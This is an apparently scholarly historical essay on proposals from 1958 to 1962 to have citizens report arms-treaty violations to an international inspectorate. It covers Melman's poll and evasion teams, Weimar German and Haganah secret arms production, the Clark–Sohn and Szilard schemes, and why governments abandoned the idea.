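The second correction is to exclude from *n* people who make a part without knowing its purpose, since they can't report a violation. Compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each worker knows only a part and few know its purpose, can shrink *n* enormously. Melman noted that the Manhattan Project had used it extensively to build the first atomic bombs. He also observed that many American companies routinely didn't tell their workers what a product was for, so a secret weapons programme could do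 the same without seeming odd. Portnoy asked how many of the thousands of people making a missile would know about the violation, and thought the number might be particularly small in the Soviet Union.

The table keeps *p* at one in 10,000 and shows the chance of at least one report.

| People who know | Everyone decides independently | 30 per cent chance that everyone is silenced |
|---|---|---|
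| 400 | 4% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 23% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 61% |
| 40,000 | 98% | 69% |
| 80,000 | over 99.9% | 70% |

If only one in a hundred of the 40,000 understands the project, the chance of exposure falls from 98 per cent to 4 per cent. It would fall further if the government chose those 400 for their loyalty.

Melman's published signs might partly remedy this by teaching a machinist to recognise an illegal part. He also suggested in a footnote, perhaps more usefully, that every government be required to give the inspectorate a list of all the places where it was doing confidential work, for whatever reason. If the inspectorate published the list, which Melman did not propose, workers would not need to know what their factory made, only that its work was secret and that the factory was missing from the list.

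### Melman's doubts about the Soviet Union

Melman commissioned an opinion poll in six countries on whether people would report violations, but he had no comparable data for the Soviet Union or its allies. He doubted that a poll there would reveal much, because polls can indicate how people will act only if people can form and express their own political views, criticise the government and dissent without serious reprisal. He thought that these conditions existed in the Soviet Union, "at best, to only a rather limited degree". Soviet industrial workers had no independent organisations, and the state had long trained people to keep information secret. Unless this changed, inspectors there could expect little help from the public and would have to rely almost entirely on their own work.

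This was a large concession because, as Feld observed, Melman's conclusion that workable inspection was possible assumed that inspection by the people would succeed. Without it, the hidden stockpiles and the untraceable fuels and electronics would again be a problem in the country that worried American negotiators most. If *q* were 10 per cent in the United States and 70 per cent in the Soviet Union, for example, the same 40,000 informed workers would expose an American violation 88 per cent of the time and a Soviet one 29 per cent of the time. The duty would thus bind the open state more tightly, which was Teller's complaint about arms limits in general.

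Bohn's approach suited a closed state better in one respect, because inspectors would go to the officials and nobody would have to seek out foreigners. But it depended on lie detectors, or on officials willing to tell the truth in front of their own government.

Melman thought Soviet conditions could change. He hoped that the presence of an international inspectorate, and its repeated invitations to cooperate, might help create an environment in which people would dare to cooperate. But this could be tested only if the Soviet government first let the inspectorate in and gave it airtime.

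## The 1958 tests of whether people would report

Nobody could test citizen reporting without a treaty, so Melman gathered the closest evidence he could find. His book contains an opinion poll, two histories of secret arms production, and the findings of three teams he had asked to look for ways to evade his inspection system. The poll was encouraging, but the histories mostly were not.

### The six-country poll

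William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, organised the poll in March 1958. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries, and the newspaper Yomiuri did the same in Japan. The interviewers asked three main questions:

- Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs or missiles?
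- If it existed, would you favour making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them?
- If you knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you report it to the organisation's local office?

The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
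|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Evan had expected support to fall from one question to the next, because each required more of the person answering. Support fell in four countries but rose in the United States. Americans who opposed the inspection body often said the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who promised to report talked mainly about obeying the law. At least a tenth of the American sample must have promised to report to an organisation they had not favoured setting up. Respect for the law therefore probably explains much of the American figure of 80 per cent. Such respect would help Melman's scheme as long as people believed their government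 really wanted them to obey this particular law.

Evan also wanted to know whether people who said yes were putting loyalty to the world above loyalty to their country. He put the same questions to 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and to 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. The inspection body was favoured by 97 per cent of the Federation members and 53 per cent of the Legion members. The gap was smaller on reporting, at 84 and 59 per cent. Evan suggested that people facing an unfamiliar question had fallen back on familiar ideas such as peace or legal duty. Both groups were small and came from New York City branches, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the Legion members were more willing than the British public to say they would report.

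In all six countries, the people who worried most about nuclear war were also the most willing to report. Evan thought this fear might powerfully encourage loyalty beyond the nation. The finding might also mean that people would become less willing to report if a treaty worked and they stopped worrying.

### How much the answers are worth

Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, judged the samples large enough to give meaningful answers, especially in Britain and the United States. In the four smaller samples, chance could move a figure by five or six percentage points either way, which isn't enough to overturn the majorities who said they would report. Melman's claim of a majority in every country was slightly exaggerated, because in Britain exactly 50 per cent said they would report.

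The makeup of the samples is a bigger problem. In Japan, 43 per cent of the sample were college graduates. In India, the poll covered areas where about a quarter of the population lived, and only 61 of the 250 people interviewed were women. Of those women, 44 per cent said they would report, compared with 69 per cent of the men. If women had made up half of the sample and answered the same way, the Indian figure would have been about 57 per cent instead of 63.

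The most important result for weapons programmes was that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers across the six countries said they would report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat concluded that scientists and engineers were the key group for citizen reporting. The 84 per cent figure is weak support for this because it comes from only 51 people, though there may be other good reasons to think so. Evan also pooled the countries, and the thousand British respondents lowered the average for everyone else. If most of the 51 were American, much of the gap could reflect the high share of Americans in general who said they would report.

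The wording of the last question probably matters more than any of this. It asked about "someone" in the country making forbidden weapons, so a person could answer yes while picturing a criminal gang or a few rogue officers, whereas Melman was mainly worried about violations by governments. The question also didn't mention the risks of reporting, such as losing a job, endangering family or being charged with treason. Evan himself thought that people might not hold strong opinions on such a new and hypothetical subject, and that weak opinions are poor predictors of action. But he also pointed out that public support for a law tends to grow after it passes, so a real treaty might make people more willing to report than the poll suggested.

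Melman argued that even if only half of those who said yes would act, that would still be massive support. His scheme could work even if far fewer acted. If only one in a hundred of the Britons who promised to report did so, a randomly chosen person would have a half per cent chance of reporting. If 400 such people knew about a violation and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would still be about 87 per cent.

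But a government would try to recruit its 400 people from the one in five Americans who did not promise to report, rather than choose them at random. That group included millions of adults, far more than any secret programme would need. The government could also try to change the minds of the rest. A poll of the general public is therefore rather weak evidence of whether the people who knew about a secret programme would report it.

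All six countries in 1958 were democracies. Rotblat suggested repeating the survey and including the former Soviet republics and countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

### Secret rearmament in Weimar Germany

Evidence of what people had actually done came from Germany between the world wars. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, submarines and paramilitary organisations. The army began evading these limits almost at once, sometimes with the civilian government's knowledge. E. J. Gumbel, a statistician and pacifist who had helped expose the evasion, wrote the account in Melman's book.

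Gumbel stressed the government's role, but he thought it had depended on public support. He traced that support to resentment of military limits that applied only to Germany, and to the poverty that followed the war and the great inflation (opening of his paper, reprinted as RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament*, 2018). A core of soldiers and nationalists carried out the secret rearmament. Part of the population opposed them, but Melman notes that Germans commonly saw helping the Allied inspectors in any way as betrayal.

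In late 1921, for example, Allied officers at a factory in Heidenau, near Dresden, found a doorway walled up so recently that the mortar was still wet. The managers refused to break the wall down, and the workmen backed them. After long negotiations, the officers got through and found barrels for light howitzers. According to *Germany and Disarmament*, a newspaper report of January 1922, the workmen had known the barrels were there. Under Melman's argument, each of these men was a possible informant, but they acted together and sided with their employer.

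Other Germans did talk. The Allied control commission offered cash for information about hidden weapons. In October 1926 dockers at Stettin became suspicious of three Soviet ships, insisted on seeing the cargo and found a huge illegal shipment of grenades for the German army. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, an amateur history site's summary of Gumbel's paper, adds that German Communists, normally fierce critics of the army, rejected the story because it reflected badly on the Soviet Union. So even people who opposed rearmament could reject a true report because of another loyalty.

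The secret was badly kept. German and French newspapers published many details, and the control commission publicly accused Germany of hiding stores of arms and training men in secret, as the 1925 press report *Germany's Rifle Stores* recorded. The commission wrote in its final report that Germany had "never disarmed, and never had the intention of disarming", but the Allies still withdrew the commission.

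The German case counts against Melman's claim that a single defector would be enough, because many people revealed parts of the programme and it continued. A report can tell inspectors about a violation without making other governments willing to respond. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, found that by the mid-1920s the German Foreign Office was not much concerned about the Allied governments learning of the violations, since they already knew about most of them and to some extent tolerated them. It worried more that voters in France and elsewhere would read about them and press their governments to act.

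### What happened to Germans who exposed it

People who reported hidden weapons risked being killed by far-right groups, which murdered those they regarded as traitors. The killings became known as the Feme murders, after a medieval secret court. Many of the victims were the groups' own members, but others were civilians who had told the authorities about weapons. Estimates range from a few dozen to several hundred victims, and the police identified few of the killers. Time described the Feme as "hidden wherever arms were hidden", on estates in East Prussia and Silesia and in Bavaria.

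One of the victims was Maria Sandmayer, a servant who had seen more than 80 rifles and some cannons on a Bavarian count's estate. She wanted revenge on her former employer and hoped for a reward. In September 1920 she went into a printing works and asked where she could report illegal weapons. According to 1190.radio's *In Vehmic Courts 100 Years of Fascist Violence*, the people there sent her to a leader of the local civil defence force instead of the police. She was dead within weeks. A well-publicised postal address like Melman's might have saved her from asking the wrong person, and his promise of protection was meant for people in her position. But the Allied commission could barely protect its own staff, and Germans assaulted some of them.

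People who published what they knew faced prosecution for treason. The best-known case began in March 1929, when Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, printed an article by Walter Kreiser that accused the army of illegally building an air force and cooperating with the Red Army. In 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced both men to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky entered prison in May 1932, and an amnesty freed him that December. The Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He had won the Nobel Peace Prize by the time he died in their custody in 1938.

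Tscheu recounts earlier cases, which had varied outcomes. In 1922 a Bavarian court sentenced Felix Fechenbach to five years, partly for passing information about paramilitary groups to the foreign press, though the state later pardoned him. In 1923 the supreme court sentenced the journalist Walter Oehme to one year. It held that the Versailles treaty bound states, not their citizens, and that "every citizen must remain loyal to his own country". Melman's reporting duty was designed to reverse that rule. In 1928 the court sentenced Berthold Jacob and his editor, Friedrich Küster, to nine months for articles about illegal army volunteers, but an amnesty spared them from serving it.

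Tscheu thinks historians have often gone too far in treating these trials as proof that the judges were enemies of the republic who crushed its critics. The supreme court convicted journalists of this kind of treason in only eleven cases, most of them involving people with communist ties. The Foreign Office often had investigations dropped because prosecutions made it look as if Germany had something to hide. Jacob said before his conviction that he was "unconcerned" about possible proceedings. The law may therefore have frightened prominent journalists less than the later fame of the Ossietzky case suggests. But a docker or a housemaid had no newspaper, lawyer or public following, and in Bavaria might have been more afraid of the Feme than of a court.

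In 1922 the chief prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, held that disclosing an illegal arms store was not in itself a crime but became one if the disclosure implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the violation. On this view, citizens could safely expose private groups, which the authorities claimed to be suppressing, but not the government. Someone who agreed with Ebermayer could have answered yes to Evan's question about "someone" making weapons and still have thought it treason to report the state.

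Many of the published reports were also unreliable. Jacob wrote his articles after eighty soldiers drowned in 1925 when a ferry sank during an exercise. He claimed that many of the dead were illegal volunteers, but according to Tscheu he relied mostly on hearsay and was wrong. Ministry officials thought this was typical of pacifist journalists, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Journalists could not inspect a barracks or question its officers. An inspectorate that received the same tip could at least have tried to check it before anyone made a public accusation.

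Public opinion hardened after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923. The republican and social democratic newspapers did not object to Oehme's conviction that summer, and one prominent liberal journalist praised the judges. *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (Bergien, 2008) describes wide support, nationally and locally, for the army's illegal mobilisation plans, and the cooperation of civilian officials. The other European powers' failure to disarm as Germans thought the treaty required also mattered. Evan found that fear of nuclear war made people more willing to report, but in Weimar Germany fear of a particular enemy seems to have made them less willing. A poll taken in one quiet month could not show which fear would be stronger in a crisis.

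### Arms-making in Palestine

The second history in Melman's book was about the Haganah, the underground army of the Jewish community in Palestine under British rule. Lieutenant Colonel Gershon Rivlin described how it made and smuggled weapons over about twenty years. Its workshops, which each employed from a handful of people to more than a hundred, produced small arms, grenades and mortars. Heavier weapons came from abroad.

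The British had advantages that few international inspectors would have. They governed the country, had an experienced army and police force, and could search ports, roads and private houses, sometimes under curfew. Yet according to Melman, they found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. He went there and spoke to many former members of the organisation. Its leaders told him they knew of no proven case of a British agent inside it.

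The people who had hidden the weapons were not neutral witnesses, and they wouldn't have known about a successful agent. But if the figure of one per cent is even roughly right, informers can't have helped the British much. In the earlier calculation's terms, *q*, the chance that loyalty or fear silences everyone at once, was close to 1.

Melman argued that support for reporting at the level his poll indicated could have frustrated secret arms production in both Germany and Palestine. Neither population, however, had freely accepted the limits on its weapons. The Allies imposed Versailles on Germany alone, and the Jewish community saw the British as foreign rulers. A treaty that bound every country equally would give people less reason to see an inspector as an enemy. But the German case also suggests that people can come to see a treaty as unequal after it is in force, if they think the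 other parties are not keeping their side.

The two cases also can't show how often insiders expose a secret programme, because Melman chose them to learn how successful clandestine production worked. He would not have included programmes that an informer had stopped early.

### The evasion teams

To find weaknesses in the proposed system, Melman set up three evasion teams and asked each to draw up a strategic plan for evading inspection. The teams worked independently. Each had a different mix of occupations, but none included soldiers or government officials. One team concentrated on secret production, another on preparations before inspection began, and the third on evasion by a second-rank power.

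The teams thought it would be very difficult to make complicated weapons in secret, even with ingenious methods, which supported Melman's view that inspection could work. But the team that studied preparations concluded that the method most likely to succeed was to hide weapons while disarmament was still being introduced. Melman agreed, and warned that the reports might dismay readers and that full-time military planners had probably thought of more methods.

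The exercise was done on paper, so the teams did not face a real inspectorate, and no one tested whether the people needed for their plans would keep quiet. The teams were amateurs and may have missed both practical difficulties and opportunities. Still, their main conclusion agrees with the National Academies' later view of hidden stockpiles.

This is also a problem for citizen reporting. People who build a missile before a treaty are doing their ordinary jobs. They know the missile exists, but not whether their government later declared it. The few who do know may have hidden it before there was a duty to report or an inspectorate to protect anyone who reported it.

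One of the teams thought that as few as six men could operate some deadly weapons systems. If each of the six had the 50 per cent chance of reporting that the British poll implied, the chance of at least one report would be 98 per cent. If only one in a hundred of the Britons who promised to report actually would, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. The scheme could tolerate that gap with 400 people, but with six its success depends almost entirely on whether people do what they told the interviewer.

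Melman replied that six men could not conduct a military campaign without the support of at least part of the population. He thought evasion could succeed only if the people running it had an "evasion mentality", meaning that they held an ideology that required them to break the treaty and thought it natural or even praiseworthy to make weapons of mass destruction. Someone had suggested to him that an international agency might watch political debate in each country for signs that a government was encouraging this outlook, but he mentioned the idea only in a footnote. It would have been hard to apply without treating ordinary nationalism as evidence of cheating.

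He hoped that early, limited agreements would reduce international tension and so weaken the evasion mentality before more ambitious disarmament began. He thought the final defence was a society in which most people found evasion unthinkable. Its citizens would be very likely to report a violation, but their government would also be less likely to attempt one. Weimar Germany was the harder case, because the nationalism that led the army to rearm also led many workers and officials to protect it.

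## Reporting as a legal duty in plans for world law, 1958–1962

When Germany's supreme court convicted Walter Oehme in 1923, it held that the Versailles treaty bound states, not their citizens. Melman wanted a treaty that bound citizens too, but he left the legal details to lawyers. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, included a duty to report in a detailed plan for world law, backed by courts and a police force.

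### The Clark–Sohn plan

Clark was a retired partner in a New York law firm, and Sohn taught at Harvard. Bingham (1959), in a favourable review titled *World Peace Through World Law by Grenville Clark and Louis B. Sohn*, reports that they had been working on the weaknesses of the United Nations Charter since October 1945. Their book, *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), printed a revised Charter beside the original and added seven annexes on subjects such as disarmament, a peace force and a judicial system.

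In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta calls the plan a minimalist one for world government because the UN would gain only the powers it needed to prevent war, though these were still enormous. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, which would have the main responsibility for peace. The Security Council and its veto would disappear. Nations would abolish their armed forces in stages over ten years, until only a UN force had weapons, and a UN Inspection Service would supervise the process. New world courts could try individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the disarmament law.

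### The reporting article, clause by clause

Rotblat reprints the two paragraphs on reporting. Under the first clause, any person with "any information concerning any violation" must immediately report all of it to the Inspection Service. The duty applies to everyone, including government ministers, and covers even minor breaches of any regulation made under the disarmament annex. It sets no standard for how reliable the information must be, so people would seemingly have to report even a rumour about a late form. The Inspection Service would therefore need enough staff to sort through a great many reports and enough access to check the serious ones.

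The clause would also work only if the UN could make law for individuals, which the existing Charter did not allow. American practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention is much more modest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting a violation* (1999), a person who learns of a violation "may notify" an office in the State Department, so reporting is optional and the report goes to the person's own government.

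The second clause requires the General Assembly to make rules for rewards. The UN would need its own money to pay them and a way to get it to people. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward inside a country whose government opposed it.

The same rules would provide asylum for people who reported and for their families. Without asylum for families, a government could punish relatives who stayed behind. But people seeking asylum need another country to admit them, and the accused government can stop them from leaving if it controls its borders. The article leaves the Assembly to solve this problem.

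The last clause forbids any nation to penalise, "directly, or indirectly", a person or organisation that gives the UN information about a violation. It would override national secrecy and treason laws where they conflicted with the duty to report. "Indirectly" presumably extends the ban beyond prison to dismissal and eviction. That protection would have mattered most in the Soviet Union, where the state employed nearly everyone. A private company is not a "nation", so in a market economy the government would have to pass a law to stop companies from sacking engineers who reported violations. It is also unclear whether the clause protects someone who reports a violation in good faith but turns out to be wrong.

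Somebody would have to decide whether a government had punished an engineer for reporting or, as it might claim, for an unrelated crime. Sohn described suitable courts in Daedalus in 1960, though for a limited arms treaty instead of full world law. He suggested eight regional courts, each with three judges from outside the region, and a court of appeal above them. Private individuals could sue the disarmament organisation if its inspectors harmed them, but his list of cases does not include a person suing their own government. An imprisoned engineer would have to depend on the organisation or another state to take up the case.

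In his essay, Sohn doesn't mention reports from citizens, but he suggests that inspectors who had used up their quota of visits could ask a court for another by showing reasonable cause to suspect a site. A worker's report would suit this purpose well, because it could be specific enough to satisfy a judge without proving the violation.

A more serious difficulty is that the courts and the peace force would be weakest in the first years of disarmament, when national armies still existed. Melman's evasion teams thought this was also the best time to hide weapons. The first people with something important to report would therefore have the least protection.

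### Bohn's criminal law

Bohn wanted every government in the treaty to make it a crime under its own law to violate the agreement or to keep a violation secret from the control agency. Each government would also have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would itself be a major violation.

This approach needs far fewer new institutions than the Clark–Sohn plan because it relies on existing police and courts. It also removes some of the conflict of loyalties, because a worker who reported would be obeying national law. Outsiders can easily check the publicity, since a foreign diplomat with a radio would notice if the broadcasts stopped, whereas finding a missile in a warehouse might take years.

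Its weakness is that the government runs the prosecutions, and a state hiding missiles would be unlikely to prosecute its engineers for keeping them secret. Portnoy expected that people would do nothing if their government's policies contradicted each other, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation.

The threat of punishment might even discourage some reports. A worker who learned of a hidden weapon in January and kept quiet until June would by then have committed a crime and might decide it was safer to stay silent. The Clark–Sohn article has a similar problem because it requires an immediate report. Both schemes would probably need an amnesty for people who came forward late.

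### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard preferred to pay people to report violations. He proposed this in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961; republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), a satire in which scientists at an institute in Vienna pass off political advice as the work of dolphins. In the story, Russian scientists at a 1987 conference explain how their country could convince the Americans that it was not hiding bombs.

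First, the Soviet leader would tell the public that any secret violation must be the work of "overzealous subordinates", and that reporting it was a patriotic duty. An international commission would keep offices in every Russian city, where informants could walk in with their whole family and make a statement. If the commission found that the statement revealed a violation, the Russian government would immediately deposit $1 million with it. The government would get the money back if it proved the information wrong.

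Informants could take their families abroad. Those who stayed would report to the commission every six months to show they had not been arrested or shot, and would receive an instalment of their reward each time. Arresting or shooting an informant would be another violation, and anyone who reported it would also earn $1 million.

Szilard meant much of this seriously. His 1961 Pugwash paper, *On Disarmament*, proposed paying Americans who revealed a major violation the same sum, free of income tax, from the President's contingency fund.

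A true report would make the informant very rich, if the informant survived. Let *s* be the chance of reaching the commission, being believed and staying safe, *G* the value of success to the informant, and *L* the loss from being caught. Someone who cared only about these outcomes would report if

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *L*

If *s* is 10 per cent, the gain from success must be more than nine times the loss from failure. If *s* is 90 per cent, the gain need only be more than a ninth of the loss, a threshold 81 times lower. Good protection could therefore encourage reporting more than a very large increase in the reward, and any sum might not be enough for someone who expected to be shot.

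A government deceived by its subordinates would also gain from a true report, since $1 million is a small sum to pay for saving the treaty. A true report would expose a cheating government's secret, but the reward itself would be a minor expense. Melman's hidden missile force would have cost at least $400 million, so the reward would add at most 0.25 per cent to that cost.

The reward would, however, raise the cost of bribing people to stay silent. Matching it for 400 people who knew the secret would cost $400 million, as much as Melman's lowest estimate for the missiles. The reward might also weaken the loyalty or fear that keeps a whole group quiet. If only the first person to report was paid, which is unspecified in the story, each worker would have to worry that a colleague would report first. But matching the reward for a store looked after by six people would cost only $6 million, and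 threatening them would cost less than bribing them.

False reports could also pay. If a false report had a one in a hundred chance of success, it would be worth $10,000 on average, more than a typical American family earned in a year at the time. The story mentions no penalty for lying, and the government bears the burden of proof. An honest government could open a named building to inspectors, but it could hardly disprove a claim that the bombs had left the building last week. Two officers might hide a weapon so that one of them could report it and share the money. Rotblat later warned that financial rewards might encourage false reporting.

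A cheating government could also exploit this by sending in false informants, disproving their stories and recovering its deposits. After a dozen such cases, the commission might be slower to believe an engineer who was telling the truth.

Workers could keep their jobs by staying silent, but if everyone did, a cheating government would keep its weapons. In an honest country, there would be nothing to report, but the continued silence would gradually make the system less useful. Szilard worried that people who kept looking for bombs without finding any would soon stop looking.

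### Hiding bombs on purpose

To keep people looking, Szilard proposed a game in the Pugwash paper. The American government would appoint committees of three to seven people, and each committee would hide a real bomb or rocket. The members could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it secret, and their salaries would double for as long as it stayed hidden. The government would describe each hiding place in a sealed, numbered envelope and deposit the envelope with the international commission, along with many others that held only a blank sheet.

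Citizens would earn a substantial reward for finding a bomb. The government would then have to produce the number of the matching envelope, and if there was none, the bomb would be illegal. Other states could open a random sample of perhaps fifty envelopes to see how many bombs were still hidden, and so estimate how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. If half of them were found each year, for example, an illegal bomb would have about a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for five years, provided it was no harder to find than the others.

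The game would test the whole system, as Melman's trial letters would test the post. It would also give informants some protection, because they could say they had thought a bomb was part of the game. Szilard argued that a government could hide its illegal bombs no better than the ones hidden for the game, but this is doubtful. The government would choose the committees, so it could put careless people on them and leave the illegal bombs to its most loyal officers. The results would then make other states too confident that illegal bombs would be found.

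Szilard was also unsure whether the Soviet government could create the right atmosphere for this approach, even if it wanted to. The Russians in his story are certain that they can do so by repeating the message, but after private conversations in Moscow in December 1960, he wrote that he had reached no final conclusion. Soviet citizens might find it hard to believe that any agency would act against the government's orders.

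### What happens when the government is cheating

All three schemes give a government duties towards the people who report on it. A government that has decided to keep illegal missiles has already broken the main part of the treaty, so these duties are unlikely to restrain it unless someone else can enforce them.

Sohn's 1960 essay proposed increasingly severe sanctions. The disarmament organisation would first ask the state to punish the individuals responsible. If the state itself violated the treaty and ignored a court order, others would cut off aid, loans and trade. Sohn expected this to work against most countries, but thought economic sanctions might be useless against a superpower. The last resort was to cancel the treaty and rearm. That threat might frighten a government into complying, but it would do little to help an engineer already imprisoned for reporting a violation.

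On paper, the Clark–Sohn plan provides stronger enforcement, since only the UN would have armed forces at the end of the ten years. The UN could then reliably enforce the clause against almost everyone. But a state with hidden nuclear missiles, the kind of violator the plan was most meant to stop, might be able to defy the UN force.

Szilard's treaty would let any great power withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Instead of trying to force the powers to comply, he relied on each one's need to keep convincing the others that it was honest. The commission could not make Russia produce the missing engineer, but the missed appointment would show within six months that something was wrong. The commission would have no such warning if the police caught the engineer on the way to make a first report, unless somebody saw the arrest and was brave enough to report it.

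A powerful state that has decided to cheat therefore probably can't be made to honour the clause, but its breach can be made visible. This helps only if other states respond. The Americans in Szilard's story doubt that their own government would abandon the treaty even over a serious violation, and the Allies' response to German rearmament supports their doubt. In the story, a great power can therefore cancel the treaty in part and return to one of several agreed higher levels of arms, instead of having to choose between doing nothing and ending disarmament.

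### The reviews and the draft treaties

Reviewers of Clark and Sohn's book argued about world government and paid little attention to how inspectors would get information. Bingham compared people who feared for national sovereignty to the American colonies that had hesitated to ratify the Constitution. Lehman (1958), in his review *World Peace Through World Law*, in effect rejected the comparison because law depends on a society with shared values and the world had none. He thought disarmament would follow from peaceful relations and could not create them, and he called Clark and Sohn's approach "at best utopian". In London, The Spectator's *Peace Through Law* (1958) recommended the book to "those with an appetite for distant prospects". None of these reviews mentions the reporting article.

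Lehman's objection still applies to the article. A worker in a country with reliable courts might obey a distant inspectorate because the law required it. But where people did not already trust the UN, the duty would depend on the shared loyalty that Lehman thought was missing.

The book found supporters, and a fund named after it held the copyright in Van Slyck's *Peace* (1963), a citizens' guide to disarmament with a preface by Senator Hubert Humphrey. Governments were also discussing general and complete disarmament, which Khrushchev had proposed to the UN in 1959 and which would abolish all national forces beyond those needed for policing. In September 1960 a scientist asked Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force. According to the New York Times report that Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev accepted the idea "on behalf of the Soviet government" and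 said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time.

A year later the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on a set of principles for disarmament. It was a short statement to guide negotiators who still had to write a treaty, though Baratta calls it a complete plan. The statement called for an international disarmament organisation whose inspectors could go wherever they needed to without a veto, but it gave citizens no part in inspection. The two sides disagreed about whether inspectors could check the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet government regarded checks on retained weapons as espionage, and a worker who reported a hidden missile would be giving inspectors the same kind of information.

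In March 1962, eighteen months after Khrushchev's offer to sign, the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty that left out inspection by the people. The United States presented an outline in April that came a little closer to Bohn's idea. It would have had states pass laws that placed obligations on individuals, with penalties for breaking them, but it did not require anyone to report a violation. It also suggested a method that Sohn had championed, in which inspectors would choose parts of a country to search, zone by zone. Portnoy found no hint of inspection by the people in a 1968 book that tried to cover every verification method negotiators had discussed since the Second World War.

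## Why governments did not adopt citizen reporting

Khrushchev's offer of September 1960 was as close as any major government came to accepting inspection by the people. Bansak (2012) dates the main proposals to the late 1950s and early 1960s. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung was still writing about the idea in 1967, but by 1971 Portnoy found that politicians and academics had "almost completely ignored" it since its early years. The brief history in the Princeton workshop report, *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, covers nothing between Szilard's story of 1961 and Rotblat's revival of the idea in 1992. Governments therefore seem to have lost interest soon after the draft treaties of 1962, and most scholars by the end of the 1960s.

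No government had formally proposed the idea, so none had to give a reason for refusing it. Any explanation must therefore rest largely on how governments treated similar proposals. The Princeton report attributes the outcome first to American worries about spying and later to satellites, which let governments watch each other without anyone's help. Other explanations are national sovereignty, Soviet secrecy and the failure of general disarmament.

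### Loyalty and spying

According to Portnoy, the most persistent criticism was that no major power would let its citizens decide for themselves when to be disloyal. A government could follow a few dozen foreign inspectors around, but an inspectorate that had its own airtime and could offer rewards and asylum would compete with the government for the obedience of every engineer in the country. *International Inspection* (1959), an early article on how such a body might work, notes that Melman's suggestion of rewards conflicted with "national definitions of loyalty and of treason".

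Portnoy replied that people needed only a one-way channel to the inspectorate, and that each government could veto what the inspectorate told the public, so that its messages promoted nothing except arms control. The veto might have calmed fears of subversion, but it would also have let a cheating government block the broadcasts that Melman thought necessary.

The Soviet government also objected that inspection without disarmament was espionage. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces this objection to 1946, when Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons first and working out the controls afterwards. During the test-ban talks of the late 1950s, the Soviet ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to arguing about mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

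This concern had a real basis. SIPRI points out that in 1955, when Moscow turned down Open Skies, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where those forces were. A worker's report could have supplied that information. Portnoy thought the danger had passed by 1971, because neither side could destroy the other's missile submarines and because deterrence worked only if each side knew roughly how strong the other was.

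In Daedalus, Pool imagined Khrushchev lecturing Soviet citizens on their duty to inspectors, but called the idea "fantastic" for the time being. He expected the Kremlin to keep treating free contact with foreigners as espionage. But he believed competition for world opinion could trap a government into concessions. When an American exhibition in Moscow showed off consumer goods, Soviet propagandists answered that their own citizens had the same things, which encouraged people to want them. Such pressure did not work for citizen reporting, since the Soviet government seems to have suffered no consequences for ignoring Khrushchev's public promise.

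Pool also disagreed with Melman about what Soviet citizens would do. He thought they were at least as likely to help inspectors as people in a free country, unless the government used terror to stop them. Many loved their country but distrusted the people running it, and some pushed unsigned notes into the hands of foreign visitors. If Pool was right, the Soviet government had more to fear from reporting than the American government did, whereas Melman's view implied that a duty to report would mainly have exposed American violations. Nobody had good evidence either way, so each government could reasonably expect to be hurt more than the other.

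In a compilation that SIPRI cites, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included intrusive inspection, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. But both governments sometimes made proposals because they expected the other to refuse. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops. Washington didn't propose citizen reporting, although it would have been a convenient way to embarrass Moscow, particularly after Khrushchev had said he would sign. This suggests that American officials either thought little of the idea or didn't want to risk the Soviets accepting it.

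### The law a reporter would break

Szilard saw the legal problem in March 1945, before the first atomic bomb exploded. In a memorandum meant for Roosevelt, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes, he recalled that Germans who gave information to Allied inspectors after the First World War had faced trial for espionage. The Treaty of Versailles had not required Germany to repeal its espionage law. He wanted physicists and engineers everywhere to be able to report violations, but only if somebody could guarantee their families' safety.

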